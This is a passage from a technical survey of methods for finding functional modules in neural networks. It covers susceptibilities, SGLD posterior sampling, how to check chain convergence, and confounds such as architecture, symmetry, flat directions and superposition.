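where E_C is an average over the restricted samples and E_full an average over the full ones. This is not quite the covariance within either set. It equals −Cov_C(K_C, g_z) minus a correction, E_C[K_C] · (E_C[g_z] − E_full[g_z]). The term E_full[g_z] is the same for every component, so it could make components look more alike than their own fluctuations would.

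Baker and colleagues interpret the susceptibility's sign after subtracting each component's mean. If it is negative, the disturbances of C that raise the average loss also raise the loss on the token, so C probably helps to predict that token, which they call expression. If it is positive, these disturbances lower the loss on the token, so C probably works against predicting it, which they call suppression.

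The susceptibility matrix has one row per component and one column per example, and it needs little storage because running averages are enough. The main cost is running a separate sampler for each component. Baker and colleagues estimate that sampling all 384 attention heads at one point in training costs about $2,000 for the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open language models, and $5,000 for the 1.4-billion-parameter version.

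Each restricted sampler moves one head and holds all the others fixed, so its samples can't show how two heads move together. Pairing samples from two restricted samplers would give a covariance near zero, however closely the heads work together. Researchers instead compare the two heads' rows in the matrix. A high correlation between rows means that the heads respond to the same examples, but it doesn't show that a change in one can compensate for a change in the other.

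### From a matrix to groups

Researchers have to put the rows on a common scale before grouping anything. An unknown constant multiplies each component's whole row of susceptibilities, so subtracting the row's mean and dividing by its standard deviation removes the constant exactly. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) then subtracts each example's mean across components. This removes the pattern in which all components respond alike, which would otherwise dominate the distances between examples. The subtraction also forces the correlations between components to average −1/(H − 1) if the H components still have equal variances afterwards. That average is about −0.07 for 16 heads, so small negative correlations mean little.

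The simplest way to look for structure is a singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of patterns. Each pattern has a weight for every component, a weight for every example, and a singular value that gives its strength. If the data are centred, principal component analysis finds the same patterns.

Principal components are not modules. Suppose four heads form two pairs, with correlations of 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 between them. The first principal component weights all four heads equally, with an eigenvalue of 2.1. The second, with an eigenvalue of 1.7, gives one pair positive weights and the other negative weights, so neither pair has its own component. Any component perpendicular to one with equal weights must have both positive and negative weights, so the presence of both signs is not evidence of two modules. The evidence comes from which heads share a sign and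 whether the same grouping appears in new samples or newly trained networks.

Clustering assigns items to groups more directly. Gordon and colleagues used it on tokens, with 780,000 tokens from a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, and their procedure runs as follows:

1. Connect each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, using the standardized susceptibilities as coordinates, and give closer pairs stronger connections.
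2. Pick a token at random and rank the others by how often a random walk that keeps returning to the starting token would visit them.
3. Among the groups formed by taking tokens from the top of this ranking, choose the one with the lowest conductance, which is the share of its total connection strength that leads outside the group (for groups that hold less than half of the total).
4. Discard the group if it contains more than 99% of the tokens the walk reached, which suggests a dense region with no clear boundary, or if it has fewer than 20 tokens. Otherwise keep it.
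5. Remove the tokens already dealt with and start again, until fewer than 0.1% remain.

This produced 510 clusters. Nobody chose that number in advance, but it depends on the thresholds. Gordon and colleagues found the results robust to reasonable changes in settings, though they acknowledge that other settings could move the cluster boundaries. Larger Pythia models gave between 241 and 358 clusters. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder in larger models and that distances are noisier in higher dimensions, so the lower counts don't necessarily mean that those models have less structure.

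Other methods require the number of groups as an input. To choose this number, a researcher can keep only the principal components whose eigenvalues exceed those of shuffled data, or find the number that gives the most similar results in two independent sets of sampling runs. A fixed correlation threshold is riskier because the correlations depend on γ.

### Covariance or precision

Two variables can be correlated only because both depend on a third. Suppose A, B and C form a chain, with correlations of 0.8 between A and B, 0.8 between B and C, and 0.64 between A and C. If all three have variance 1, inverting their covariance matrix gives the precision matrix

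| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.78 | −2.22 | 0 |
| B | −2.22 | 4.56 | −2.22 |
| C | 0 | −2.22 | 2.78 |

The partial correlation of two variables is their correlation after removing the linear effect of all the others. For variables i and j it equals −Pᵢⱼ/√(PᵢᵢPⱼⱼ), where P is the precision matrix. For A and C it is zero, because B accounts for their whole correlation of 0.64 = 0.8 × 0.8. For A and B it is 0.62.

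Whether A and C belong together depends on what B is. If B is a weak connection between two modules, the precision matrix correctly separates them. If all three are successive steps of one circuit, the covariance keeps them together, while the precision matrix shows which steps are directly linked. A method that follows these links can still recover the whole chain.

For single weights, the Gaussian approximation gives the precision matrix without sampling, as nβH + γI. Its off-diagonal entries are nβ times those of the Hessian, so γ affects only the diagonal. In the toy network with two correlated inputs, a and c had a correlation of −0.01 at γ = 100, but their partial correlation, which holds b and d fixed, is −8,000/10,100, or about −0.79. The plain correlation hid the coupling because it included changes in a that b offset and changes in c that d offset.

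Estimating a precision matrix from samples requires more samples than variables. A few hundred independent samples are plenty for 16 component summaries but far too few for 3 million weights, unless the researcher assumes that most entries are zero or otherwise stabilizes the inverse. Inversion also magnifies errors. Elliott and Murfet note that inverting the susceptibility matrix can magnify an error of size δ to about δ/σ² for a pattern with a small singular value σ. They recommend adding a small constant to damp the weak patterns, though this introduces some bias. Centring each example across components makes the rows sum to zero, so their covariance matrix has no inverse.

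Controlling for the wrong variable can create a link as well as remove one. Suppose A and C are independent with variance 1, and B is their sum plus independent noise of variance 1. Then A and C are uncorrelated, but their partial correlation given B is −0.5. The average loss is roughly such a sum, so including it among the observables could make unrelated components appear to compensate for each other.

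### Grouping by shared response

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker et al., 2025) compares gene co-expression analysis to grouping components by their susceptibilities. Biologists measure the activity of many genes under many conditions and group the genes whose activity rises and falls together. They infer that an unfamiliar gene probably has a similar role to the known genes in its group, a principle called guilt by association. In the analogy, components correspond to genes and examples to conditions.

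This assumes that components that respond to the same examples work on the same task. That is a reasonable starting point because every step of a circuit should matter on the inputs where the circuit operates. But components can also respond together just because their inputs tend to occur together, as when one signal switches on two genes with unrelated roles.

The toy network with two pairs of weights can show this failure. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are both zero on half the examples, and on the other half each is √2 or −√2, with independent random signs. The inputs are uncorrelated, so the loss splits into a separate term for each pair, and the pairs ab and cd are independent under the posterior. But x₁² and x₂² are equal on every example, so in the Gaussian approximation the two pairs have identical susceptibility profiles, with a correlation of 1. Grouping by shared response would therefore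 put them in the same candidate module, even though the covariance of the products ab and cd would be zero in samples where all four weights vary.

The same assumption applies to grouping examples. Gordon and colleagues split the distribution of next tokens into patterns, which they call modes, and show that a token's susceptibility is a weighted sum of the model's responses to these modes. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities. However, tokens that differ only in a pattern the model has not learned will also have similar susceptibilities, so a cluster can reflect a mechanism the model has or a distinction it fails to make.

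## Drawing the posterior samples

Every covariance described so far is an average over the localized posterior, so it can only be as good as the samples behind it. Researchers usually draw them with SGLD, which starts at the trained weights w* and repeats the update

w_{t+1} = w_t − (ε/2)[nβ∇L_B(w_t) + γ(w_t − w*)] + √ε·η_t.

Here ε is the step size, L_B is the average loss on a small random batch of B examples, and η_t is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1 for every weight. The bracketed term moves the weights toward lower loss and back toward w*, while the noise keeps them from settling at a single point. If ε is small enough and the sequence of weight settings (the chain) is long enough, those settings approximate draws from the localized posterior.

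How small and how long depends on the curvature. Along a direction with curvature λ, let k = nβλ + γ. In the quadratic approximation, each step multiplies the displacement from w* by 1 − εk/2 and adds noise of variance ε. The chain takes roughly 2/(εk) steps to settle, and its variance then is

(1/k) × 1/(1 − εk/4).

A finite step size raises the variance above its correct value of 1/k, mostly in the steepest directions, and the chain diverges once εk reaches 4.

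The toy network that computes ab shows why this matters for covariances. At nβ = 10,000 and γ = 100, k is 20,100 when both weights rise together and 100 when they move in opposite directions, and the correct correlation is −0.99. At ε = 0.00019, just below the point of divergence, the smaller variance comes out 22 times too large and the correlation weakens to −0.80. At ε = 0.00001, the smaller variance is only 5% too large, but the flat direction takes about 2,000 steps to settle. Correlating the endpoints of many 200-step chains would give −0.94. The same step size has to work for both directions, which is harder in real networks because their curvatures vary far more.

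Random batches also add noise. The covariance of this noise matches that of the gradients of individual examples, so it inflates the variance most where those gradients vary most. The ratio of this noise to the intended noise is proportional to ε(nβ)²/B. Raising nβ tenfold would therefore require a batch 100 times larger, or a step size 100 times smaller, to keep this ratio the same.

### Procedure, settings and costs

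In practice the work goes in this order:

1. Choose nβ and γ together. The loss restrains the weights more than localization does only along directions whose curvature exceeds γ/nβ.
2. Choose the step size. Start with the largest ε that gives a loss record without spikes, then halve it and see whether the covariances change.
3. Choose the batch size, using the ratio above.
4. Choose the burn-in, meaning the early steps to discard because the chain has not yet settled. It should be several times 2/(εγ), the settling time of a flat direction.
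5. Choose the number of chains and the number of draws from each. At least two chains are necessary to check anything, and four is common.
6. To study one component, clamp the other weights by setting both their gradient steps and their noise to zero.
7. Run the chains and record the observables at each draw, which takes much less storage than recording the weights.
8. Check convergence before grouping anything.

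Baker and colleagues ran four chains on their 3-million-weight transformer, with nβ = 30, γ = 300 and ε = 0.001. They took 200 draws per chain with batches of 64 to measure responses to whole datasets, and 100 draws with batches of 16 for individual tokens. The dataset measurements covered every attention head at 29 points in training and used ten A100 GPUs for about 20 hours each. The token measurements covered the final weights of four separately trained models and used sixteen A100s for 50 hours each.

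At these settings, a chain settles along a flat direction in about 7 steps, so the chains were long enough for that. Successive draws are still quite correlated. If every step yields one draw, 200 draws from one chain give about as much information about a weight in a flat direction as 16 independent draws, and all four chains together give about as much as 65. Because γ/nβ is 10, localization rather than the loss mainly set the spread along any direction with curvature below 10. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of the SGLD settings on susceptibilities is not well understood.

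They estimate the cost for one set of weights as

m × C × (T + kF),

where m is the number of components, C is the number of draws (around 100), T is the cost of a training step, k is here the number of datasets, and F is the cost of running the model forward once. For the 410-million- and 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia models, the totals given earlier come to about $5 and $13 per head. They expect no serious obstacle up to 10 billion parameters and think that sampling only some of the heads could cut the cost a lot. Repeating the analysis at logarithmically spaced points in training typically costs about as much as the training itself.

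### A benchmark with known answers

No one knows the true posterior of a language model, so it is hard to tell whether a sampler works on one. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested samplers on deep linear networks instead. These networks only multiply the input by several matrices in succession, so they can compute only linear functions. Their weights still have many flat directions, for the same reason that the matrices W_O and W_V of an attention head do. Their local learning coefficient also has an exact formula, against which a sampler's estimate can be checked.

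Hitchcock and Hoogland generated 100 random problems in each of four size classes, from about 100,000 to 100 million weights. The networks had between 2 and 40 layers, and each layer's matrix had a 50% chance of having its rank lowered. They started each sampler at the true weights, ran it for 50,000 steps, and used only the last 5,000. They compared the estimated coefficient with the true one over a range of step sizes.

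They tested plain SGLD, two versions that adapt the step size of each weight (one based on RMSProp, the other on Adam), and two samplers that use momentum, SGHMC and SGNHT. Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of the plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where its average error was near zero. The two adaptive versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, varied less from network to network, and more often ranked the networks in the correct order. Their advantage was less clear in the smallest class.

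The likely reason is that plain SGLD uses one step size for every direction. RMSProp keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides that weight's step size by the square root of that average. This shortens the steps for weights with large gradients and lengthens them for weights with small gradients, so the settling times become more alike. Such rescaling is called preconditioning. The Adam version did about as well, but Hitchcock and Hoogland preferred RMSProp because its failures are easy to notice. When the step size is too large, RMSProp's recorded loss spikes and its estimates exceed the theoretical maximum by orders of magnitude, while the Adam version gets worse gradually. On one attention head of a four-layer language model, RMSProp again gave steadier estimates than plain SGLD.

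No proof supports the benchmark's empirical results. Existing proofs that SGLD converges require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly with distance. The loss of a deep linear network with M layers is a polynomial of degree 2M, which breaks this condition for two or more layers. Far enough from the minimum, a gradient step overshoots and lands even farther away on the other side, and the chain never returns.

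For finding modules, a bigger limitation is that the local learning coefficient depends only on the average loss. A sampler that hardly moved along flat directions could still get the coefficient right, because movement there doesn't change the loss. But flat directions contribute most of the weight covariance, so a good score on this benchmark is only weak evidence that a sampler gets the distribution of the weights right.

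Preconditioning can distort the estimated covariance. Fixed scale factors don't change the posterior the chain converges to, because they rescale the gradient step and the noise together. But RMSProp's factors change as the chain moves, and exact sampling then requires a correction term that Hitchcock and Hoogland's pseudocode omits. The distortion is larger if the chain stops before it converges. Each weight's variance then grows in proportion to its step size, so a weight whose gradients are ten times smaller gets ten times the variance, regardless of the posterior. Principal components of the raw covariance would pick out such weights first. Converting covariances to correlations removes the difference in scale, but the samples still come from a chain that has not converged.

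### Chains that leave the neighbourhood

A localized posterior is supposed to describe networks that behave much like the trained one. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, checked whether networks sampled with SGLD behave this way. They tested Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, on predicting closing brackets. They sampled four attention heads, one MLP layer and the full model, each at four points in training, and ran two chains for each of these 24 cases.

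Their own earlier sweep of the model used weak settings, with nβ = 1.77 and γ between 0.012 and 0.1. The median chain ended at a distance of 4.76 times the typical size of a weight. The loss gradient contributed about a hundred-thousandth as much to each step as the noise did. For the fully trained model, sampling all the weights raised the loss from 1.38 to 10.56, close to the 10.83 that uniform guessing among the 50,304 tokens would give.

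The standard settings of the reference software did not solve the problem. With γ = 100 and nβ = 636 or 1,700, the weights moved by about three times their typical size at a step size of ε = 0.00001, and by about seven times at ε = 0.0001. None of the chains ended with predictions close to the original ones. The distance was the same at both values of nβ, so the noise determined it, not the loss. At the smaller step size, the loss on the brackets often fell below that of the trained model, because the gradient was fine-tuning the model on the task. Estimates of the local learning coefficient, which should never be negative, were negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases.

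Much stronger localization did keep the chains close. Ji and colleagues calculate that limiting the weights' movement to 5% of their typical size takes a γ of about 700,000, where the loss gradient is negligible. The samples then come from the localization term alone, so the weights are independent, each with variance 1/γ. Their covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity and contains no modules. Losses on different examples would still covary, because examples with similar gradients respond similarly to the same random change in the weights. To first order, though, that covariance is the dot product of the two examples' gradients divided by γ, which can be computed without sampling.

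It isn't clear how far this applies to smaller models. With a γ of 300, which Baker and colleagues used, a weight in a flat direction has a standard deviation of 0.058. That is more than twice the size of a typical weight in Pythia-1B, about 0.024, but small networks usually have larger weights. Comparing the spread with the size of the weights, and the sampled predictions with the original ones, takes very little compute and would show whether it applies to a given model.

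### Keeping the draws where predictions are preserved

Ji and colleagues address this by defining the permitted region explicitly. A draw counts only if the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions is at most 0.02 nats, the loss changes by at most 0.1 nats, and accuracy changes by at most two percentage points. No weight matrix may move by more than half its typical weight size. They apply the prediction tests at the draw and at points a quarter and half of the way to it. They also replace the loss with the divergence from the original predictions, so that the trained weights are an exact minimum and the chain cannot fine-tune them.

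For most of their measurements, they disturbed one component at a time with Gaussian noise of radius r, in units of the typical weight, instead of running a chain. They then weighted each draw by e^(−τK), where K is the divergence and τ plays the role of nβ. They used 128 random directions, each with both signs, for a total of 256 draws. At r = 0.025, all 256 draws stayed inside the region for 99.96% of the combinations of component and training step. At r = 0.2, they all did for only 52%.

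The reweighting works only while the weights e^(−τK) are roughly equal, when the posterior is still close to the starting noise. To reach larger τ, Ji and colleagues ran chains with a Metropolis correction, which accepts or rejects each proposed step so that the step size introduces no bias. They sampled seven components at six points in training, with three radii and five values of τ from 100 to a million. Of 630 settings, 405 passed their convergence test. Failures were concentrated at τ of 100,000 and above, where the steepest directions force small steps and the chains move too slowly along the others. They were also concentrated among MLP layers at the largest radius, where the chains left the region. At the two smaller radii, the chains passed where τ was 10,000 or less, but the posterior there was still essentially the starting noise, so those samples gave little information about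 which weights move together.

It may be possible to avoid sampling with a chain, which has to converge. At r = 0.025, the average divergence agreed with its quadratic approximation to within 0.04%, which suggests that the Gaussian formula describes the weight covariance inside the region well. Ji and colleagues also drew directly from this Gaussian. They generated a random vector whose covariance is the precision matrix τF + I/r², where F is the Fisher information matrix, and solved a linear system to multiply the vector by the inverse of that matrix. The result has exactly the covariance (τF + I/r²)⁻¹. Every draw stayed inside the region, at radii up to 0.025 and τ up to 64 million. They used the draws to study average losses and didn't look for groups of weights. A Gaussian also can't be used to distinguish parts in series from parts in parallel, so drawing from it would lose the extra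 information that sampling with a chain was meant to provide.

### How a short chain fakes structure

When the pull toward w* is weak relative to the noise, SGLD is close to a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that such a walk looks highly structured even though its steps are random. Most of its variance lies in a few principal components, and its position along each one follows a cosine over time.

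The reason is fairly simple. Suppose the walk takes n steps of length 1 in a space with far more than n dimensions. Random steps in such a space are almost perpendicular to each other. The positions at step s and a later step t have the first s steps in common, so their dot product is about s. The n × n matrix of these dot products has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the covariance of the weights, up to a constant factor. Apart from one corner, its inverse has 2 on the diagonal and −1 on either side, so it takes second differences. Taking second differences of a cosine gives back the same cosine times a constant, here 2 − 2cos(πk/n) for the k-th one. The cosines are therefore the eigenvectors of both matrices when n is large, and the k-th variance is about n²/(π²k²). Subtracting the mean position leaves this unchanged. As a share of the total it is

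6/(π²k²),

or 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third.

These shares don't depend on the network, the data or the number of steps. A researcher who found that two components explained 76% of the variance might conclude that the weights form two big groups, even though a random walk with no loss function would give the same result. Correlations between pairs of weights are misleading too, because two weights that wander independently have a root-mean-square correlation of about 0.49, however long the walk. With 400 independent samples, the root-mean-square correlation would be 0.05.

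A pull toward w* ends this behaviour, but only after the chain has run long enough to settle. The table compares the settling time of a flat direction, 2/(εγ), with the length of the chains.

| Chains | γ | ε | Steps to settle | Length of chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | 300 | 0.001 | 7 | 100 or 200 draws |
| Ji and colleagues, standard settings | 100 | 0.00001 | 2,000 | 160 steps |
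| Ji and colleagues, earlier sweep, one head | 0.012 | 0.000025 | 6.7 million | 160 steps |

By this measure, all the chains in the table were random walks except those of Baker and colleagues. Chains settle sooner in directions with high curvature, but this doesn't help much. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein argue that the directions with the least curvature come to dominate the principal components, even if there are relatively few of them.

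Correlating losses instead of weights doesn't remove the problem. As a walk moves away from the trained weights, most losses rise together, so nearly every pair of examples is positively correlated. In Ji and colleagues' earlier sweep, the average loss was higher in the second half of the retained draws than in the first in 90.5% of cases. A chain that is still moving downhill has a similar problem, because all the weights that take part in the drift appear to belong together. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found both effects in ordinary training, where the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25 million weights, moved much like a random walk with a steady drift.

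### Checking the chains

The most useful test is to run independent chains. Every random walk produces cosines, but their directions in weight space differ each time, so a group of weights produced only by the random walk should not reappear in another chain. The chains need different noise and different batches, because a shared order of batches can push them the same way. A common measure of agreement is R̂, which compares the pooled variance of all the chains with the variance within each one and is close to 1 when they agree. Ji and colleagues required R̂ below 1.01 and the equivalent of at least 400 independent draws. Passing on one quantity does not guarantee passing on another. Of the 405 settings that passed on the average loss, only 329 passed on every quantity the researchers recorded. Anyone publishing a covariance should apply the test to the product of the two weights' deviations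 from their means, because the covariance is the average of that product.

Split-half agreement extends this to the groups. The experimenter computes the matrix and the grouping separately from each half of the samples and compares the results. The two halves must consist of different chains. Halves made of alternate draws from one chain will agree almost perfectly even for a random walk, because neighbouring draws are nearly the same network.

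Longer runs help show whether a chain has settled. Doubling the length of a random walk roughly doubles the variance of each weight, while a settled chain's variance stays about the same. Plotting the chain's position along the leading components over time also helps. If the first component traces half a cosine wave and the second a full one, and they account for about 61% and 15% of the variance, there is good reason to distrust any grouping based on them.

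Ji and colleagues repeated their SGLD runs with identical noise but without the loss gradient, a control that deserves wider use. Any grouping of weights that still appears in these runs cannot have come from the loss. For the covariance between losses on different examples, the control shows how much comes from similar gradients alone.

Finally, the experimenter should repeat the analysis at several values of γ and nβ. The correlations will change, as they did in the toy network, but a real module should keep roughly the same members over a reasonable range. Stability can still mislead, because results can also be stable when the loss has little effect on the draws. When Ji and colleagues doubled or halved the radius or τ for a set of 18 components, the ranking of the components by estimated learning coefficient hardly changed (rank correlations of at least 0.975), but the estimates changed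 in almost exactly the proportion expected if the loss had no effect on where the draws fell. The range of settings should therefore include some at which the loss visibly narrows the spread of the weights, with variances well below 1/γ in at least some directions.

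## Correlations that do not come from shared function

Even perfect samples from the localized posterior would contain correlations that do not come from shared function. Some come from how the network is connected, some from symmetries that exist regardless of what it has learned, and some from weights that have little effect on its output. Superposition causes a different problem because a single weight can be part of several circuits, and then it does not belong to just one group.

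### Architecture

The Hessians of neural networks tend to be nearly block-diagonal. Entries that pair weights feeding the same neuron are much larger than entries that pair weights of different neurons. These blocks are there before training starts, so they are not evidence that training has divided the network into modules. In *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) computed the Hessian of a small image classifier with 8 hidden neurons and 100 classes at its random starting weights. They found 108 blocks, one for each hidden neuron and one for each output.

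They attribute the structure to two forces. The static force comes from the architecture and is easiest to see in the output layer. With squared error, the weights into one output affect only that output's error, so their mixed second derivatives with the weights into any other output are exactly zero. With the −log p loss that language models use, raising one output's probability lowers the others', so these mixed derivatives are no longer zero. At random starting weights, though, they are smaller than the second derivatives among weights into the same output by a factor of about C − 1, where C is the number of classes.

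For two hidden neurons i and j, the shared block contains the factor Σ_c v_ci v_cj, where v_ci is the weight from neuron i to output c. Random weights have random signs, so most of this sum cancels. The corresponding factor for a single neuron, Σ_c v_ci², has no negative terms, so the ratio of the first sum to the second shrinks as 1/√C, where C is the number of outputs. Dong and colleagues prove these rates for random data and networks with at most one hidden layer. At the same rate, the ratio for a language model with 32,000 output tokens would be around 0.006, but the proof doesn't cover networks that deep.

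The dynamic force comes from training and acts on entries that pair weights in different layers. With the −log p loss, these entries form regular stripes at the start of training, which fade as the network learns. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (Zhang, 2026) reports the same fading in a four-layer network and calculates that the stripes are proportional to how far the loss is above its minimum. Not all of the coupling between layers can be proportional to this excess loss. In the toy network that computes ab, the mixed second derivative is 2ab − 1, which is ab plus the error ab − 1. When training brings the error to zero, ab is 1, so the entry is still 1.

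Zhang also finds blocks in transformers. In the query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends, each block corresponds to one head. In most other matrices, each block corresponds to one row. The embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, has one block per token, and the size of the block depends on how common the token is. A method that sorted the embedding weights by their variance might therefore only sort tokens by frequency.

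The weight covariance has roughly the same blocks as H. If H were exactly block-diagonal, nβH + γI would be too, and so would its inverse, which is the weight covariance in the Gaussian approximation. Weights in different blocks would then have zero covariance. Correlations among the weights of one neuron or head are therefore weak evidence of a module.

The small entries outside the blocks can also add up to a large effect, so treating them as zero would be a mistake. Suppose 1,001 weights each have a curvature of 1 and every pair has a mixed second derivative of 0.01. Leaving out γ, any two weights have a correlation of about −0.0009, which would take over a million independent samples to detect, but the variance of the weights' sum is 11 times smaller than it would be if they were independent. Something similar happens in GPT-2. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*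 (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) measured how the gradient for one weight changes when all the weights move in a random direction. Weights in other layers contributed about five times as much as weights feeding the same neuron, even though their individual Hessian entries were much smaller. Attention heads are not independent either. They share their inputs and the loss, so computing them separately doesn't make the Hessian block-diagonal (*Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures*, 2026).

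The control is to repeat the analysis on an untrained network of the same shape. If its groups look like those of the trained network, the groups are not evidence of anything learned. An untrained network is not at a minimum of the loss, so a sampler will start training it. Replacing the loss with the divergence from the network's own starting predictions avoids this, and Ji and colleagues made the same replacement for trained networks. In the Gaussian formula, the replacement means using the Fisher matrix F instead of H for both networks. A stricter control is a network trained on shuffled labels, because it has gone through training without a real pattern to learn.

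### Symmetry

Scaling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor is a flat direction, so these weights covary whatever the neuron does. If w is the list of incoming weights and v the list of outgoing ones, the direction is s = (w, −v), and it adds about

ssᵀ/(γ‖s‖²)

to the covariance. Two positive incoming weights therefore tend to rise together while positive outgoing weights fall. This pattern can be predicted from the trained weights without drawing any samples. For a neuron with 1,000 weights it is only one direction in 1,000, so it may be faint in any single pair. Attention heads have much more of this freedom. In a head with 64 internal dimensions and a residual stream of width 256, W_V and W_O have 32,768 weights between them, so their 4,096 free directions are one in eight. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes a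 similar freedom between the query and key matrices.

The data do not constrain the weights along these symmetry directions. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) proves that the loss gradient has no component along a symmetry and confirms this in a small attention model. The measured share of the gradient along the symmetry directions was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, zero up to rounding error, compared with 0.35 for random numbers of the same shape. During sampling, only the noise and the pull toward w* move the weights in these directions.

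The correlations also depend on how training happened to divide the scale between the incoming and outgoing weights. At a = 10 and b = 0.1, the toy network computes the same function as at a = b = 1, but with nβ = 10,000 and γ = 100 the correlation is −0.71 instead of −0.99. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, study this problem for Gaussian posteriors used to estimate a network's uncertainty. They rescale every neuron to a standard balance between incoming and outgoing weights before fitting the Gaussian. Equivalently, one can keep the original weights and use a localization strength of γ/α² for a weight that is α times its balanced value. In the example this gives a strength of 1 for a and 10,000 for b, and the correlation returns to −0.99.

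This makes the answer consistent but doesn't remove the correlation that the symmetry causes. To remove it, one can use quantities that the symmetry leaves unchanged. These are ab in the toy network, the matrix vwᵀ for a ReLU neuron, and, for an attention head, W_O W_V and the corresponding product of the query and key matrices. The matrices can be large. In the head described above, W_O W_V has 65,536 entries, twice as many as W_O and W_V combined, although only 28,672 of them can vary independently. If the samples stay close to w*, it is simpler to subtract each sample's component along the symmetry directions.

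A good control is to multiply each neuron's incoming weights by a random positive factor, divide its outgoing weights by the same factor, and repeat the analysis. This rescaling doesn't change the network's function, so a functional module should keep its members.

Permutation is a different kind of symmetry. Swapping two hidden neurons within a layer, along with all their weights, doesn't change the network's function, so neuron 5 in one trained network need not correspond to neuron 5 in another. This rarely affects chains that start at the same w* and stay nearby. But pooling samples from separately trained networks without first matching their neurons makes the covariances of every pair of neurons in the layer tend toward the same average, which hides any modules within that layer.

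*On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) studies how these symmetries affect the ordinary posterior, which has a Gaussian prior centred on zero instead of a pull toward trained weights. It begins with a linear network that has one input, M hidden units and one output. When the network fits a line of slope k, the covariance between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights is k/M. This covariance is positive when the slope is positive, but the localized posterior gives a negative correlation for the same pair, because it leaves out the solutions in which both weights are negative. The sign of a raw weight covariance therefore depends on how much of the weight space the samples cover.

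For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, they show that the covariances near the smallest-norm solutions shrink as 1/M², under assumptions that they did not verify for particular networks. Intricate patterns still remained in both covariance matrices when they drew samples from two networks of different sizes trained on a small regression dataset. They conclude that the weights of large networks still depend on the data. Rescaling alone would produce some of these patterns, so the patterns are not yet evidence of modules.

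### Flat directions

Unused weights, like symmetries, create flat directions. If a ReLU neuron doesn't switch on for any input in the dataset, all its weights can change without affecting the loss. Kobialka and colleagues show that the posterior covariance along such directions is that of the prior, which corresponds to the variance of 1/γ in the localized posterior.

A small fraction of unused weights can dominate the covariance matrix. Suppose 90% of a network's weights have a curvature of 1 and the other 10% are unused. At nβ = 10,000 and γ = 100, each used weight has a variance of about 0.0001 and each unused one a variance of 0.01. The unused weights then account for 92% of the total variance, and the leading principal components describe only those weights, in an order determined by sampling noise.

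Larger networks are likely to have more correlations of this kind. Kobialka and colleagues grouped hidden neurons with similar activations and looked for combinations whose total effect was constant across the training data. In larger networks, they found such combinations at nearly every posterior sample.

Converting covariances to correlations gives every weight the same variance, so the unused weights no longer dominate, but they still count as much as the used ones. A better remedy is to rescale by function change, so that a movement of the weights counts only as much as it changes the predictions. Multiply each sample's deviation Δ by F^{1/2}, the symmetric square root of the Fisher matrix. The squared length of the result, ΔᵀFΔ, is about twice the divergence between the old and new predictions. If H and F agree, the variance along a direction of curvature λ changes from

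1/(nβλ + γ) to λ/(nβλ + γ).

This is zero for a flat direction and close to 1/(nβ) for a steep one. In the example above, the unused weights now have zero variance, and the used ones keep a variance of about 0.0001.

The full Fisher matrix is too large to compute for most networks, but an approximation can use only its diagonal, multiplying each weight's deviation by √Fᵢᵢ. This removes unused weights, but not flat directions that combine several used ones. In the toy network that computes ab, both diagonal entries are 1, so the rescaling leaves the samples unchanged. The full matrix removes the flat direction because F is zero along it. Recording the changes in predictions or example losses directly has much the same effect without computing F. Both versions of the rescaling are also limited to second order. For the loss w₁²w₂² at w₁ = w₂ = 0, the second derivatives are all zero, so a rescaling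 based on them would discard both weights and the coupling between them.

Halving γ and sampling again tests whether flat directions explain a group. The variance of an unused weight will double, while that of a well-constrained weight will hardly change. If the variance doubles for most weights in a group, the group is probably a collection of weights the network doesn't use on this dataset.

### Superposition

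The remedies so far assume that each weight belongs to one module, but superposition undermines this assumption. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the text being in French. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, so the connections between features have to share weights.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, gives a simple case. A network has to double two features but has only one dimension to store them in. It can represent one feature with positive numbers and the other with negative numbers, and a single weight of 2 then doubles both. Assigning that weight to only one feature's circuit would leave the other circuit incomplete.

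A small example shows what sharing does to the covariances. Suppose a linear neuron has an incoming weight s and outgoing weights a and b. Half of the inputs need sa = 1, the other half need sb = 1, and the loss is half the mean squared error. At s = a = b = 1, with nβ = 10,000 and γ = 100, the Gaussian formula gives these correlations:

| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| s with a, and s with b | −0.97 |
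| a with b | 0.94 |
| sa with sb | less than 0.01 |

The weights a and b never act on the same input, but they correlate at 0.94 because both compensate for changes in s. Any method that divides the weights into separate groups will either put all three together or assign s to only one of its two circuits. The precision matrix helps a little because its entry for a and b is zero, but it can't be used to assign s to a single circuit, since s belongs to both. The products sa and sb are nearly uncorrelated, as are the losses on the two kinds of input, so a method that groups examples could separate the two tasks here even though no partition of the weights can.

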